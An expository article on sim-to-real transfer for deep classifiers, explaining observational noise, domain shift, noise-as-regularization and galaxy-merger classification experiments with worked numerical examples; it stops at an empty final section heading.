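# Sim-to-real transfer of deep classifiers and the role of matched observational noise

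## What is sim-to-real transfer, and what counts as observational noise?

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of training a model on data from a computer simulation and then using it on data from the real world. It is most familiar in robotics, where a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damaging any hardware. Astronomers, physicists and developers of driving software also use it, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) treats the difficulty of moving from simulated to real data as a general machine learning problem. The simplest model to think about is a classifier, which assigns an observation, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes.

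Researchers simulate data mainly to get labels. A classifier learns from examples whose correct class is already known, but for many scientific questions nobody knows the correct class, such as whether a smudge on a photograph of the sky is two galaxies merging. Bottrell, Hani and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep learning predictions of galaxy merger stage* that sorting real galaxies by eye is subjective and depends on image quality, while spectroscopic surveys, which can confirm that two galaxies are neighbours, miss many of the closest pairs. For a simulated merger, the correct class is recorded, along with the mass ratio, gas content and orbit.

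These labels are exact, but they depend on a chosen definition. Bottrell and colleagues count a galaxy as "post-merger" for up to 500 million years after its two central black holes were last more than 500 parsecs apart. This rule is unambiguous in a simulation, but nobody could apply it to a photograph.

Simulation can also provide more data and more examples of rare classes. J-PAS is a sky survey that measures the brightness of objects in 54 narrow colour bands. López-Cano, Abramo and colleagues (2026), in *J-PAS*, had about 52,000 real J-PAS objects with reliable labels and about 1.5 million simulated ones. Distant quasars (very bright galactic centres) make up less than 2% of either set, so there are at most a thousand or so real examples, compared with more than 20,000 simulated ones. The team made the simulated objects by passing real spectra from another instrument through a model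 of the J-PAS filters and noise, so the labels come from spectroscopy. In driving, the rare cases are also the dangerous ones. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that road tests alone would need hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, whereas a simulator can repeat the same near-collision as often as needed.

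Zero-shot transfer means applying the simulation-trained model to real data without training it on any real data. López-Cano and colleagues use a strict version, which also rules out reweighting or recalibrating the model with real observations. For language models, the term has a looser sense, in which a model attempts a new task without any labelled examples of it. Zhao and Ting (2026) use this looser sense in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*.

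A deep classifier is a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers. The early layers respond to simple local patterns such as edges and spots, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. This turns the image into a list of learned features, which Zhao and Ting call a representation. The last layer turns the features into a probability for each class. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these probabilities with the known labels and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Zhao and Ting use "generalization" to mean success on new examples from the same source and "transfer" to mean continued usefulness after the instrument or the population changes, and a network can generalize well but transfer poorly.

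### The observation as an equation

It helps to write down what the classifier receives:

x = A(s, z) + n

Here x is the recorded data and s is the signal, which determines the label. The nuisance factors z change the recording without changing the label. A is the instrument's response, which maps s and z to the average recording, and n is the observational noise, the random variation that measurement adds. The observation model is the part of a simulator that supplies A, z and n after the simulated physics has supplied s.

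In a galaxy image, s is the galaxy's true distribution of light. The atmosphere and the telescope smear every point of that light into a small blob, called the point-spread function (PSF). Bottrell and colleagues put the blob's average width at 1.36 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) in red-band images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a large ground-based survey, with a standard deviation of 0.22 arcseconds between fields. The blur belongs to z because it doesn't change whether the galaxy is a merger.

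Then the detector counts. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that should collect N electrons on average collects a number that scatters around N with a standard deviation of √N. The sky glows too: *AstroSURE* (2026) lists sunlight scattered by dust in the solar system, emission from the air, and heat from the telescope itself. The electronics contribute an error of their own when they read the pixel out. Ye, Shen and Xu (2026), in *From Observation to Ground Truth*, write the count C in one pixel, for an exposure of t seconds, as

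C = Q + ε, with Q ~ Poisson[t(S + B)] and ε ~ Normal(0, σ²)

where S is the rate of electrons from the blurred galaxy, B the rate from the sky, and σ the read noise. They use exposures of 60 seconds and a read noise of 3 electrons.

Suppose, for illustration, that the sky yields 10 electrons per second in a pixel and a bright part of the galaxy yields another 5. After 60 seconds the galaxy has contributed 300 electrons, against a scatter of about 30. A faint tail of stars that yields 0.1 electrons per second contributes only 6 electrons in the same time, against a scatter of about 25. This is a problem because astronomers look for faint tails, among other features, when they identify a merger. Subtracting the average sky does not reduce the scatter. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images with Spatially Varying Backgrounds* (2025) points out that an image taken against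 a brighter sky keeps its larger variance after the subtraction.

The sky therefore contributes to both terms of the sum, its average brightness as a nuisance factor and its fluctuation as noise. The noise n can also depend on the other term, even though the two are added. In the model of Ye and colleagues, the variance of the count is t(S + B) + σ², which grows with the galaxy's own light. A simulator that adds the same Gaussian noise to every pixel is therefore slightly wrong, and the size of the error depends on the pixel. With the rates above, empty sky and the faint tail have nearly identical scatter, and only the bright core has noticeably more.

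Finally, an image can contain unrelated objects. To test how much realism a merger classifier needs, Bottrell and colleagues pasted some of their simulated galaxies into real survey fields, at random positions that avoided placing them on top of other objects. The real fields also contained foreground stars and unrelated galaxies. An unrelated neighbour is a nuisance factor, and a troublesome one in this task, because a merging pair also looks like two galaxies side by side. What counts as a nuisance depends on the question, as Zhao and Ting stress, and someone counting all the galaxies in the field would want to include the neighbour.

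### Level and structure

Noise has a level, which is its typical size, and a structure, which is everything else about its distribution, such as whether errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated, whether errors form a pattern across the image, and how often extreme values occur. Two noise sources can have the same level but very different structures.

Correlation is the clearest case. If 100 pixels have independent errors of the same size σ, the error of their average is a tenth of σ. If each pair of pixels has a correlation of just 0.05, the error of the average is about a quarter of σ, by the standard formula σ√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N], where N is the number of pixels and ρ is the correlation. The noise in any single pixel is the same in both cases, but a network that averages light over a faint region of this size has to work with more than twice the error.

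Spatial patterns behave similarly. Ye and colleagues give their simulated sky a slight tilt, with an amplitude of 0.2% of its brightness. At the invented rates above, that is about one electron. This is small compared with the scatter of 25 electrons, but it does not average away, and the tail to be detected is only six electrons. Heavy tails, in the statistical sense, mean that extreme values are more common than a Gaussian distribution allows. Gaussian noise alone would produce a pixel at least five standard deviations from the mean about once in 90 images of 139 by 139 pixels, the size Bottrell and colleagues use. On a real detector, a single cosmic-ray hit can produce such a pixel in any exposure.

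*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes robots' real sensor noise as often non-Gaussian, correlated in time and dependent on the state of the robot and its surroundings. A depth camera, for instance, measures less precisely at greater distances and loses data at the edges of objects. Many simulators nonetheless add Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

Matched noise is simulated noise whose level and structure both come from measurements of the real instrument. Many simulations match only the level. Bottrell and colleagues added Gaussian sky noise to some images, drawing its level from statistics covering 1.12 million survey galaxies, and used real sky for others, which also captured the structure.

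### Three places where a simulation can be wrong

A simulator models every term in the equation and can get any of them wrong. The noise n can have the wrong level or structure. The nuisance factors z can be wrong if the simulator leaves out neighbouring objects or applies too little blur. Errors in the response A belong in the same group as errors in z, because both change the recording without changing the label. The content s can also be wrong, in which case the simulated galaxies differ slightly from real ones.

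More realistic blur and noise would not fix content errors. The merger simulations that Bottrell and colleagues used leave out the energy that black holes release as gas falls into them, because physicists do not yet understand well how that energy couples to the surrounding gas. The simulations also come from only four model galaxies, all of them discs. Leaving out the black hole energy may be harmless for this task, since Bottrell and colleagues argue that gravity produces most of the visible signs of a merger, whatever the gas physics. Studying the camera could not settle that argument, because it is about galaxies.

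*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) uses a toy model of cosmic-ray detection to separate nuisances from physics. A cosmic ray sets off a shower of particles in the atmosphere, stations on the ground record pulses, and a network estimates the energy of the original particle. This is estimation rather than classification, but the same reasoning applies. A wrong pulse shape is a nuisance because it is a fault in the simulated detector, whereas the rate at which the signal weakens with distance r from the shower's centre is physics. In the simulation, the signal falls as (r/800 m)⁻³. If the true exponent were −3.2, a station 1,600 metres from the centre would receive 13% less signal than the simulation predicts for the same energy, and a network using that station's signal would underestimate the energy by 13%. Adding noise to the pulses would make the estimate more variable without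 removing the bias.

The distinction matters in practice. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the robotics version of the problem into components and notes that each needs a different remedy, so engineers have to identify the fault before they change anything.

### The gap and the shift

The sim-to-real gap is a difference between two scores:

G = performance in simulation − performance in reality

Both terms use the same trained model and the same measure, the first on unseen simulated test data and the second on real data. A classifier with 95% accuracy on simulated images and 80% on real ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. The same subtraction works for an AI agent (a language-model system that pursues a task over many steps), with its task completion rate in place of accuracy.

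Aljalbout and colleagues reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and call the absolute difference in scores the "performance gap". Lambertenghi and colleagues find that the fields studying driving simulation use overlapping and inconsistent terms, and their own "simulation-to-reality gap" refers to differences between simulated things and their real counterparts. The distinction between environments and scores matters because a robust model's score can change very little even when the environments differ greatly.

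G is signed because a classifier can score higher on real data than in simulation. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of a common class right and 60% of a rare one, both in simulation and in reality. On a simulated test set split evenly between the classes, it scores 77.5%. On real data, where the rare class is 2% of the total, it scores 94.3%. G is then about −17 points, although the classifier is no better at telling the classes apart on real data. Errors in the real labels also affect G, because a perfect classifier will appear to make mistakes on 5% of cases if 5% of the labels are wrong. A small G doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since the model can be equally poor in simulation and on real data.

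Domain shift is the usual explanation for a gap. The source domain is the data a model trains on, here simulated data, and the target domain is the data it is meant for, here real data. López-Cano and colleagues define domain shift as a difference between the two domains in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y). This distribution can change in several ways, since it equals both p(y | x)p(x) and p(x | y)p(y).

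In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation from input to label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training on one social media platform and testing on another. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same as before, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct for label shift when the new proportions are known, using Bayes' theorem to convert the old probabilities into new ones. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For example, the same article is local news in one town but not in the next. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) suggests that concept shift is perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because p(y | x) is what a classifier estimates.

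Astronomers tend to treat the mismatch between simulated and real data as covariate shift. *From Simulations to Surveys* (2025) does so explicitly, assuming that p(y | x) is about the same for simulated and real galaxies. That assumption is only approximate when the noise differs. Suppose two equally common classes produce readings of 0 and 1, respectively, plus Gaussian noise, and the instrument reads exactly 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the second class is 99.97% likely. If the standard deviation is 1, it is only 62% likely. So, at least for faint objects, a wrong noise model changes the relation between input and label as well as the inputs.

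## Why does a classifier trained on clean simulations fail on noisy data?

Training gives weight to any feature that helps separate the classes in the training data. In a noiseless simulation, faint or fine detail can be the most reliable feature, because nothing disturbs it. In real data, detector noise may hide that detail. The network still gives the detail the same weight, so its answer then depends mostly on the noise.

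Networks readily use fine detail that people can barely see. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs, which cover 1,000 classes, filtered to keep only the finest detail. The filtered pictures were nearly invisible to people, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly. Yin and colleagues suggest that such networks break down under small disturbances because ordinary training does not reward robustness.

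A network that classifies galaxy mergers can fail in the same way when only the noise changes. In *DeepMerge*, Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues (2020) made two versions of the same simulated images, both with the Hubble Space Telescope's blur, and added random sky noise to one. A network trained on the clean version classified 79% of clean test images correctly, but only 47% of noisy ones, and it recognized only 3% of the mergers in the noisy images. Mergers made up about 53% of the images, so it would have scored about the same by answering "non-merger" every time. Ćiprijanović and colleagues think the network had learned subtle structures that the noise then hid. Maps of the image regions that most influenced each decision fit this account. For mergers, the clean-trained network drew on large, complex regions at the galaxies' edges, while a network trained on noisy images drew on more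 compact ones. However, the maps are coarse, and the paper shows only a few examples.

### A worked example with two features

The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented example. Two equally common classes differ in two features. In the simulation, feature 1 averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a variance of 0.04 within each class. Feature 2 averages +2 and −2, with a variance of 1. The scatter is Gaussian and independent between the features. Feature 1 represents the fine detail, since its class averages are closer together but it has very little scatter.

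A linear classifier computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and picks a class by the sign. For data like these, the best weight for each feature is proportional to the separation of the class means divided by the variance. Using half the separation, since only the ratio of the weights matters, the clean simulation gives

w₁ = 1/0.04 = 25 and w₂ = 2/1 = 2

For the positive class, the score has mean m = w₁ + 2w₂ and variance s² = w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the features in the test data. The accuracy is Φ(m/s), the probability that a normally distributed value is less than m/s standard deviations above its mean. On clean test data, m and s² both equal 29, so m/s is about 5.4 and the classifier makes fewer than one mistake in ten million.

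If the real sensor adds noise with a variance of 4 to feature 1 and none to feature 2, the mean score is still 29, but the variance becomes 625 × 4.04 + 4 × 1 = 2,529. Then m/s is 29/50.3 = 0.577 and the accuracy is 72%. Nearly all the scatter in the score comes from feature 1. A classifier that used only feature 2 would have an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, so the real data still contained enough information to classify accurately.

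With matched noise, feature 1 has a variance of 4.04 in the training data too, and w₁ falls from 25 to 1/4.04 = 0.248. Both m and s² are now 4.248, m/s is 2.061, and the accuracy is 98.0%. The table gives the same calculation for other choices of training noise, with the same real sensor used for every test.

| Variance added in training | w₁ | w₂ | m/s on real data | Accuracy on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
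| None | 25 | 2 | 0.577 | 72% |
| 4 on feature 1 (matched) | 0.248 | 2 | 2.061 | 98.0% |
| 16 on feature 1 (standard deviation doubled) | 0.062 | 2 | 2.027 | 97.9% |
| 2 on each feature | 0.490 | 0.667 | 1.533 | 94% |
| 4 on feature 2 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 70% |

Where noise is added can matter more than how much is added. Doubling the noise's standard deviation lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, but putting the correct total variance on the wrong feature lowers it by 28 points, which is slightly worse than adding no noise at all.

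Excess noise does little harm here only because feature 2 separates the classes so well. However noisy feature 1 is in the training data, the classifier can at worst ignore it and still reach 97.7% accuracy from feature 2. If the averages of feature 2 were ±0.5 instead of ±2, training with matched noise would give 76% accuracy, and training with the doubled standard deviation would give 73%. Anyone who deliberately trains with exaggerated noise, as robotics engineers often do in domain randomization (training across widely varied simulator settings), is relying on the data having other informative features.

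The example uses a formula for the best weights, whereas real networks learn their weights step by step. *Feature Dropout* (2022) studied step-by-step training in a linear model with one weak feature and 50 dominant ones. Adding noise to the dominant features partway through training sped up the learning of the weak one, with little harm to the others. The model was trained to match altered copies of the same item rather than to classify, but the noise shifted learning toward the weak feature, as the formula predicts.

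### Lost in the network, or lost in the data?

A drop in accuracy under noise could mean that the information has been lost, or only that the network relies on the wrong features of the data. Retraining can distinguish the two. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) used this test in *The Lift Spectrum* on a single-pixel camera, which projects a series of patterns and records one total brightness for each. Their system rebuilds an image from 512 such readings, and a network then marks which pixels belong to the object. They scored the overlap between the marked and true object pixels out of 100, using simulated readings of handwritten digits.

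The network trained on clean data scored 57.9 when the noise was 1% of the signal's variation, 36.0 at 10%, and only 0.6 at 32%. After retraining with 10% noise, it scored 57.8 at that level, about as well as it had at 1%, so the readings at 10% noise still contained the information it needed. The retrained network still scored only 33.5 at 32% noise, but training on a mixture of noise levels raised this to 49.9. Each retrained score comes from a single training run.

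Han and colleagues also built a network that takes the 512 readings directly, without first rebuilding an image. It was also trained without noise, yet it scored 56.3 at the 10% level and 56.1 at the 32% level. The difference comes largely from how each system rescales its input. The raw readings include one very large value that reflects the scene's total brightness, so after rescaling to a fixed range, the noise amounts to at most 0.4% of that range. In the rebuilt image, this value is a uniform background that the rescaling removes, so the same noise amounts to between 3.5% and 6.7% of the range. The harm therefore depends on how large the noise is relative to the features the network uses, not only on the sensor's noise level.

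### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

There is a classical account of what training noise does to a network. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a small amount of noise to the inputs has the same effect as penalizing the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. (Tikhonov regularization is the practice of adding a smoothness penalty of this sort to the training error.)

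The derivation goes as follows. Let y(x) be the network's output, t the correct answer, and E the average of ½(y(x) − t)². Training with noise replaces x with x + ξ, where each component of ξ has mean zero and variance η² and is uncorrelated with the others. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

We then put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, while ξᵢξⱼ averages to η² when i = j and to zero otherwise. This leaves E plus two terms proportional to η². One contains the squared slopes (∂y/∂xᵢ)², and the other multiplies the error y − t by the curvature of y.

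The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop's contribution was to show that it drops out. At the minimum, y(x) is already within order η² of the average correct answer for that x, so the curvature term contributes only at order η⁴. The noisy error then has the same minimum, to order η², as

E + (η²/2) × average of Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

The argument assumes a network flexible enough to reach that average answer. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers, except that the penalty varies in weight between examples. The weight is p(1 − p) when the penalty is written in terms of the raw score that becomes the probability p, so it is about 25 times larger at p = 50% than at p = 99%.

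A linear score has no curvature, so with squared error the equivalence is exact at any noise level. It therefore holds in the two-feature example, even though the noise variance there is 100 times the variance of feature 1. The noise adds a penalty proportional to 4w₁² and no penalty on w₂. Minimizing squared error plus this penalty on clean data gives weights in the same ratio as training with matched noise.

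Bishop's result assumes noise that is the same for every input, but real noise usually has structure. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, extended the result to structured noise. In their derivation, the penalty applies only to directions in which the noise varies, and it is heavier where the noise varies more. They classified which digit a person was imagining from magnetic recordings of the brain, which also pick up heartbeats and eye movements. They separated out these disturbances, rescaled them to realistic strengths and mixed them into other recordings. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 77.6%. This supports adding noise where it occurs in practice, but the data came from only one person, and the study did not test a simulator because the recordings were real.

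The equivalence between input noise and a direct penalty on sensitivity concerns where training ends up, but the route there can differ. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) found that the updates training makes to a two-layer network have two main components. One is driven by the remaining prediction errors across the bulk of the data, and the other by the single direction in which the data vary most. Input noise can strengthen the first, and the penalty can strengthen the second. The two methods might therefore produce different networks if training stops early.

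Training on noisy images tends to make a network rely less on fine detail. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) argues this for impulse noise, which destroys information at random points, using a Taylor expansion much like Bishop's. Yin and colleagues measured the effect for Gaussian noise. Their noise-trained networks handled fine-grained disturbances far better than ordinary networks but did worse on fog and reduced contrast, which alter an image at coarse scales. When noise was confined to the coarsest scales, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

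Adding coarse noise to the training data does not always help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every spatial scale, and the network became worse at classifying foggy images. Accuracy fell from 74% to 46% in the heaviest fog and from 96% to 91% in the lightest. The reason may be that the variation in fog has a spatial arrangement that random noise lacks, even when both vary equally strongly at each scale. The experiment doesn't establish this, but it does show that training on noise can reduce accuracy on a real disturbance even when the noise matches that disturbance by a sensible statistical measure.

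### A bound on the error in the target domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one domain to another. For every classifier h in a chosen class H, such as all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the error rate on real data and ε_S(h) the error rate in simulation.

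The divergence d measures how differently classifiers can behave on the two sets of inputs, D_S and D_T. Any two classifiers from H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these rates over all possible pairs. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so researchers can estimate d from unlabelled real data.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier in H for which that sum is smallest. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that one cannot then expect to find a good target classifier by training on the source domain alone.

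The bound holds because the error rate of h on target data is at most the rate at which h and h* disagree there plus the error rate of h* there. Measuring the disagreement on source data instead changes it by at most ½d. The disagreement on source data is at most the sum of the source errors of h and h*. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ.

In the two-feature example, the clean-trained classifier has almost no error in simulation but 28% error on real data. The classifier trained with matched noise has 1.7% error on clean data and 2.0% on real data, so λ is at most 3.7%. The two classifiers therefore disagree on at most 1.7% of the clean inputs but at least 26% of the real ones. This means ½d is at least 24 percentage points, so the divergence accounts for nearly all of the failure. Testing on clean simulations would give little indication that one of the classifiers will fail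 on real data.

Matching the noise removes the divergence d but raises the source error, because noisy data are harder to classify. When the source and target are identical, the source error is 2.0%, d is zero and λ is 4.0%. Even in this ideal case, the bound is about 6%, three times the actual error of 2.0%. Estimating d from a finite sample adds a term that grows with the flexibility (VC dimension) of H. With a VC dimension of 1,000, 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 5.6, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1. For deep networks, the formula is therefore useful for separating the causes of failure but not for predicting an error rate.

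### What matched noise cannot repair

Noise may destroy some of the information that the classifier needs. In the two-feature example, no classifier can exceed 98.0% accuracy on the real sensor, whereas almost perfect accuracy was possible on clean data. *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise* (2016) found the same pattern in photographs. For each noise setting, the classifier trained on that setting did best, but the highest scores came from training and testing on clean images. In DeepMerge, training and testing on noisy images gave 76% accuracy, three percentage points below the clean result.

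However, the information needed for classification may still be in the noisy data even when retraining doesn't fully restore accuracy. At the highest noise level, Han and colleagues' image-reconstruction system stayed about eight points below its clean score even after training on mixed noise. The network that took equally noisy readings directly as input lost almost nothing, so the remaining loss may come from the reconstruction method.

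Errors in the simulated content are a separate problem from mismatched noise. *The Importance of Being Adaptable* (2025) describes how a model can "overspecialize" by learning unphysical artifacts of a simulation. The paper concerns the masses of galaxy clusters, for which the labels again have to come from simulations. To imitate the move to real data, the study trains on clusters from one simulation and tests on clusters from another. Adding correct detector noise would hide an artifact only if the artifact were faint.

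Correct noise can even make errors in the simulated content more harmful. If the simulator in the two-feature example is wrong about feature 2, and that feature really has the same average in both classes, the classifier trained with matched noise gets 55% accuracy on real data because it puts most of its weight on feature 2. The clean-trained classifier mostly ignores feature 2 and gets 69%.

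## Does adding realistic noise to simulated galaxy images help?

Two experiments, by Bottrell and colleagues in 2019 and Ćiprijanović and colleagues in 2020, first showed that merger classifiers need realistic training images. Adding noise to the training images helped in both. In the 2019 experiment, however, adding noise and blur that matched the survey's statistics produced only about a fifth of the accuracy gain from fully realistic training. The team got the rest only by pasting the simulated galaxies into real images of the sky that contained other stars and galaxies.

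### One collection of galaxies, six sets of images

Bottrell and colleagues trained networks to sort galaxies into three classes: isolated galaxies, merging pairs, and post-mergers. A pair counts as merging from 100 million years before the galaxies' first close approach until they coalesce. The images came from simulations of 23 mergers and of each of the four model galaxies evolving alone. The team took 30 moments from each merger's pair phase and 15 from its post-merger phase, and rendered each from four directions, which gave 2,760 pair images and 1,380 post-merger images. They rendered the isolated galaxies from many more angles, then added rotated, shifted and zoomed copies until every class had at least 10,000 images.

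This collection has six versions, with two kinds of picture at three levels of realism each. The simpler kind, a stellar map, shows where the simulated stars are without accounting for their ages or any dust. The other kind takes more computation and uses radiative transfer, which follows packets of light from the stars through the galaxy's dust. It produces separate images in three colour bands.

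The three levels of realism were as follows:

- Ideal images have no noise, and no blur beyond the size of the camera's pixels.
- Semi-realistic images have Gaussian blur and Gaussian sky noise, at strengths matched to the Sloan survey.
- Fully realistic images are simulated galaxies inserted into real Sloan images.

For each of the six sets, the team trained ten networks on different random selections of 70% of the images, then tested every network on all six sets. The galaxies and the network design stayed the same throughout (apart from the number of colour bands), so differences in accuracy come from how the team made the images.

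### Inserting a simulated galaxy into the sky

The team released the code for the realistic images as RealSim, and later merger studies have adapted it. The insertion works in five steps:

1. RealSim picks a real galaxy at random from a catalogue of Sloan galaxies and fetches the survey images that contain it. Crowded fields hold more catalogued galaxies, so they come up more often, as they would for real targets.
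2. A source-finding program marks every object in the red-band image. RealSim then chooses a random position for the simulated galaxy, on the sole condition that its centre does not land on a marked object.
3. RealSim reconstructs the point-spread function at that position, separately for each colour band, from files that the survey supplies.
4. It converts the simulated image into electron counts using the field's own calibration, blurs it with the reconstructed point-spread function and adds Poisson noise for the galaxy's light. It adds no sky noise, because the real image already contains some.
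5. It converts the result back into brightness units, adds it to the survey image, and cuts out a square about 56 arcseconds wide around the galaxy.

The cutout therefore keeps the real sky's noise and any neighbouring objects. Before training, the team put every image on a logarithmic brightness scale and set the top of the scale from the central 20 by 20 pixels. Otherwise, a bright star elsewhere in the frame would compress the target galaxy into a narrow range of grey.

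### What the networks scored

The table gives the median accuracy over the ten networks for the most informative combinations. "Dust" marks the images made with radiative transfer.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, dust | Ideal, dust | 96.0% |
| Ideal, dust | Fully realistic, dust | 48.9% |
| Semi-realistic, dust | Fully realistic, dust | 56.2% |
| Fully realistic, stellar maps | Fully realistic, dust | 79.6% |
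| Fully realistic, dust | Fully realistic, dust | 87.1% |
| Fully realistic, dust | Semi-realistic, dust | 88.4% |

No network trained on ideal or semi-realistic images of either kind exceeded 60% accuracy on the fully realistic dust images, where guessing would give 33%. The networks trained on ideal images lost 47 percentage points, although the simulated galaxies were the same.

Semi-realistic training gained 7 points over ideal training, and fully realistic training gained another 31. Despite the smaller first gain, noise and blur alone can ruin a classifier. Networks trained on ideal images also performed very poorly on the semi-realistic ones, which contain no added neighbours. How much each ingredient appears to contribute depends on the order in which they are added, and the experiment had no set with neighbours but without noise.

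### Neighbours mistaken for companions

The semi-realistic networks erred in one direction, classifying isolated galaxies and post-mergers as pairs. Bottrell and colleagues attribute these errors to the networks treating unrelated objects in the frame as merging companions.

Training could produce such a rule because the isolated runs contain a single galaxy, and in a post-merger the two galaxies have already become one. A second galaxy in a semi-realistic training image is therefore nearly always a companion. In real images, an unrelated foreground star or distant galaxy can appear beside any galaxy. A better noise model would not have added these neighbours to the training images.

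The ideal networks could recognize a pair without seeing both galaxies. The frame covers about 50 kiloparsecs (160,000 light-years) and often leaves the second galaxy out, yet the networks classified such pairs very accurately, presumably from the distortion of the remaining galaxy. They were still vulnerable to a misleading feature even though this valid one was available.

Bottrell and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, applying the networks trained on fully realistic images to semi-realistic ones. Accuracy was 88.4%, slightly higher than the 87.1% on fully realistic images. The share of isolated galaxies misclassified as pairs fell by four percentage points, and the share of post-mergers by two. Training with neighbours therefore did no harm on images without them. This makes sense because some patches of real sky are nearly empty, so the training set would have included galaxies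 with and without neighbours.

The paper describes neighbours as the only difference between the semi-realistic and fully realistic images, but its account of the image sets shows others. The sky and the shape of the blur are Gaussian in the semi-realistic images and real in the fully realistic ones. The semi-realistic procedure also draws the noise and blur independently in each colour band, whereas in a real exposure they are related across bands. This last difference can't be the main cause, because the single-band stellar maps failed in much the same way. The bias toward "pair" also suggests that neighbours are the cause, since there is no obvious reason why correlated sky noise would look like a second galaxy. However, the experiment didn't include neighbours pasted onto a Gaussian sky, or galaxies inserted only into empty patches of real sky. Either test would have separated the effect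 of the neighbours from that of the noise's structure.

Another way to deal with neighbours is to remove them before classification. *Enhancing Galaxy Classification with U-Net Variational Autoencoders. III* (2026) takes 1,400 clean images of real galaxies and inserts one to three unrelated stars or galaxies with random shapes and brightnesses into each, repeating this ten times per image. One network learns to recover the clean image, and a second classifies the result. This suits classes based on a single galaxy's shape, such as discs. For mergers, the first network would still have to solve the original problem of distinguishing a companion from an unrelated object.

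### How much does the dust matter?

With radiative transfer, one simulated galaxy seen from one direction takes 253 megabytes at the resolution the team used, compared with about 1 megabyte for a stellar map, so a million images would need some 250 terabytes. Networks trained on fully realistic stellar maps still reached 79.6% on the dust images, 7.5 points below the networks trained on dust images but far above any network trained on carefully rendered galaxies without a realistic sky. Bottrell and colleagues conclude that observational realism matters more than radiative transfer.

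Colour explains a little of the 7.5-point difference, since the stellar maps have only one band. Networks trained and tested on a single band of the fully realistic images with dust reached 86.0% accuracy in red light and 84.8% in the near-infrared i band, which the stellar maps imitate. The remaining five points or so presumably come from dust and the uneven brightness of young and old stars.

As with noise, the direction of the mismatch between training and test images matters as well as its size. Networks trained on ideal stellar maps scored 90.2% on ideal dust images, but networks trained on ideal dust images scored only 80.2% on stellar maps. The distortions visible in a stellar map are still there when dust and young stars are added, but a network trained on dust images can come to depend on details that stellar maps lack.

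This saving in computation has two qualifications. The team set the total brightness of each stellar map from the matching radiative transfer image, so the simpler images still relied partly on radiative transfer. The result also concerns nearby galaxies in visible light. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). First Euclid statistical study of galaxy mergers* (2025), which also trains on simulated images without dust, warns that omitting dust may matter for its most distant galaxies. The light observed from those galaxies was emitted as ultraviolet, which dust absorbs strongly enough to change a galaxy's apparent shape.

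### Why 87.1% is not an accuracy on real galaxies

The "fully realistic" test images still show simulated galaxies, from the same 23 mergers and four discs as the training images, and only their surroundings are real. Bottrell and colleagues say this collection is too narrow to train a network for real use, and they did not apply theirs to real galaxies. Using the same simulated galaxies throughout let them isolate the effect of the observation model. It also means that 87.1% is the accuracy to expect when the simulated physics has no errors, which is never true in practice.

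Some of the mistakes point to errors in the simulated galaxies themselves. Many isolated galaxies that the ideal networks misclassified as pairs came from early in their simulations, before they had settled from their artificial starting conditions. They had unusually bright rings and spiral arms, which the networks apparently treated as signs of a disturbance. Real galaxies have no such starting conditions, and a more realistic sky would not have removed the problem.

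The random split between training and test images is another possible weakness, since images of the same merger at different moments could end up in both sets and make the test too easy. To check this, the team trained a network without images from one merger or from a second with the same starting conditions, then tested it on the first. It did about as well as before. This is reassuring, but the check covers only one merger and only the ideal stellar maps.

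All the galaxies are also at the same distance, a redshift of 0.046 (roughly 600 million light-years). By the paper's dimming formula, each patch of the same galaxy would be about 2.4 times fainter at a redshift of 0.25, while the sky noise would stay the same. Noise would probably account for more of the difficulty in a survey that reaches that far.

### The same question with noise alone

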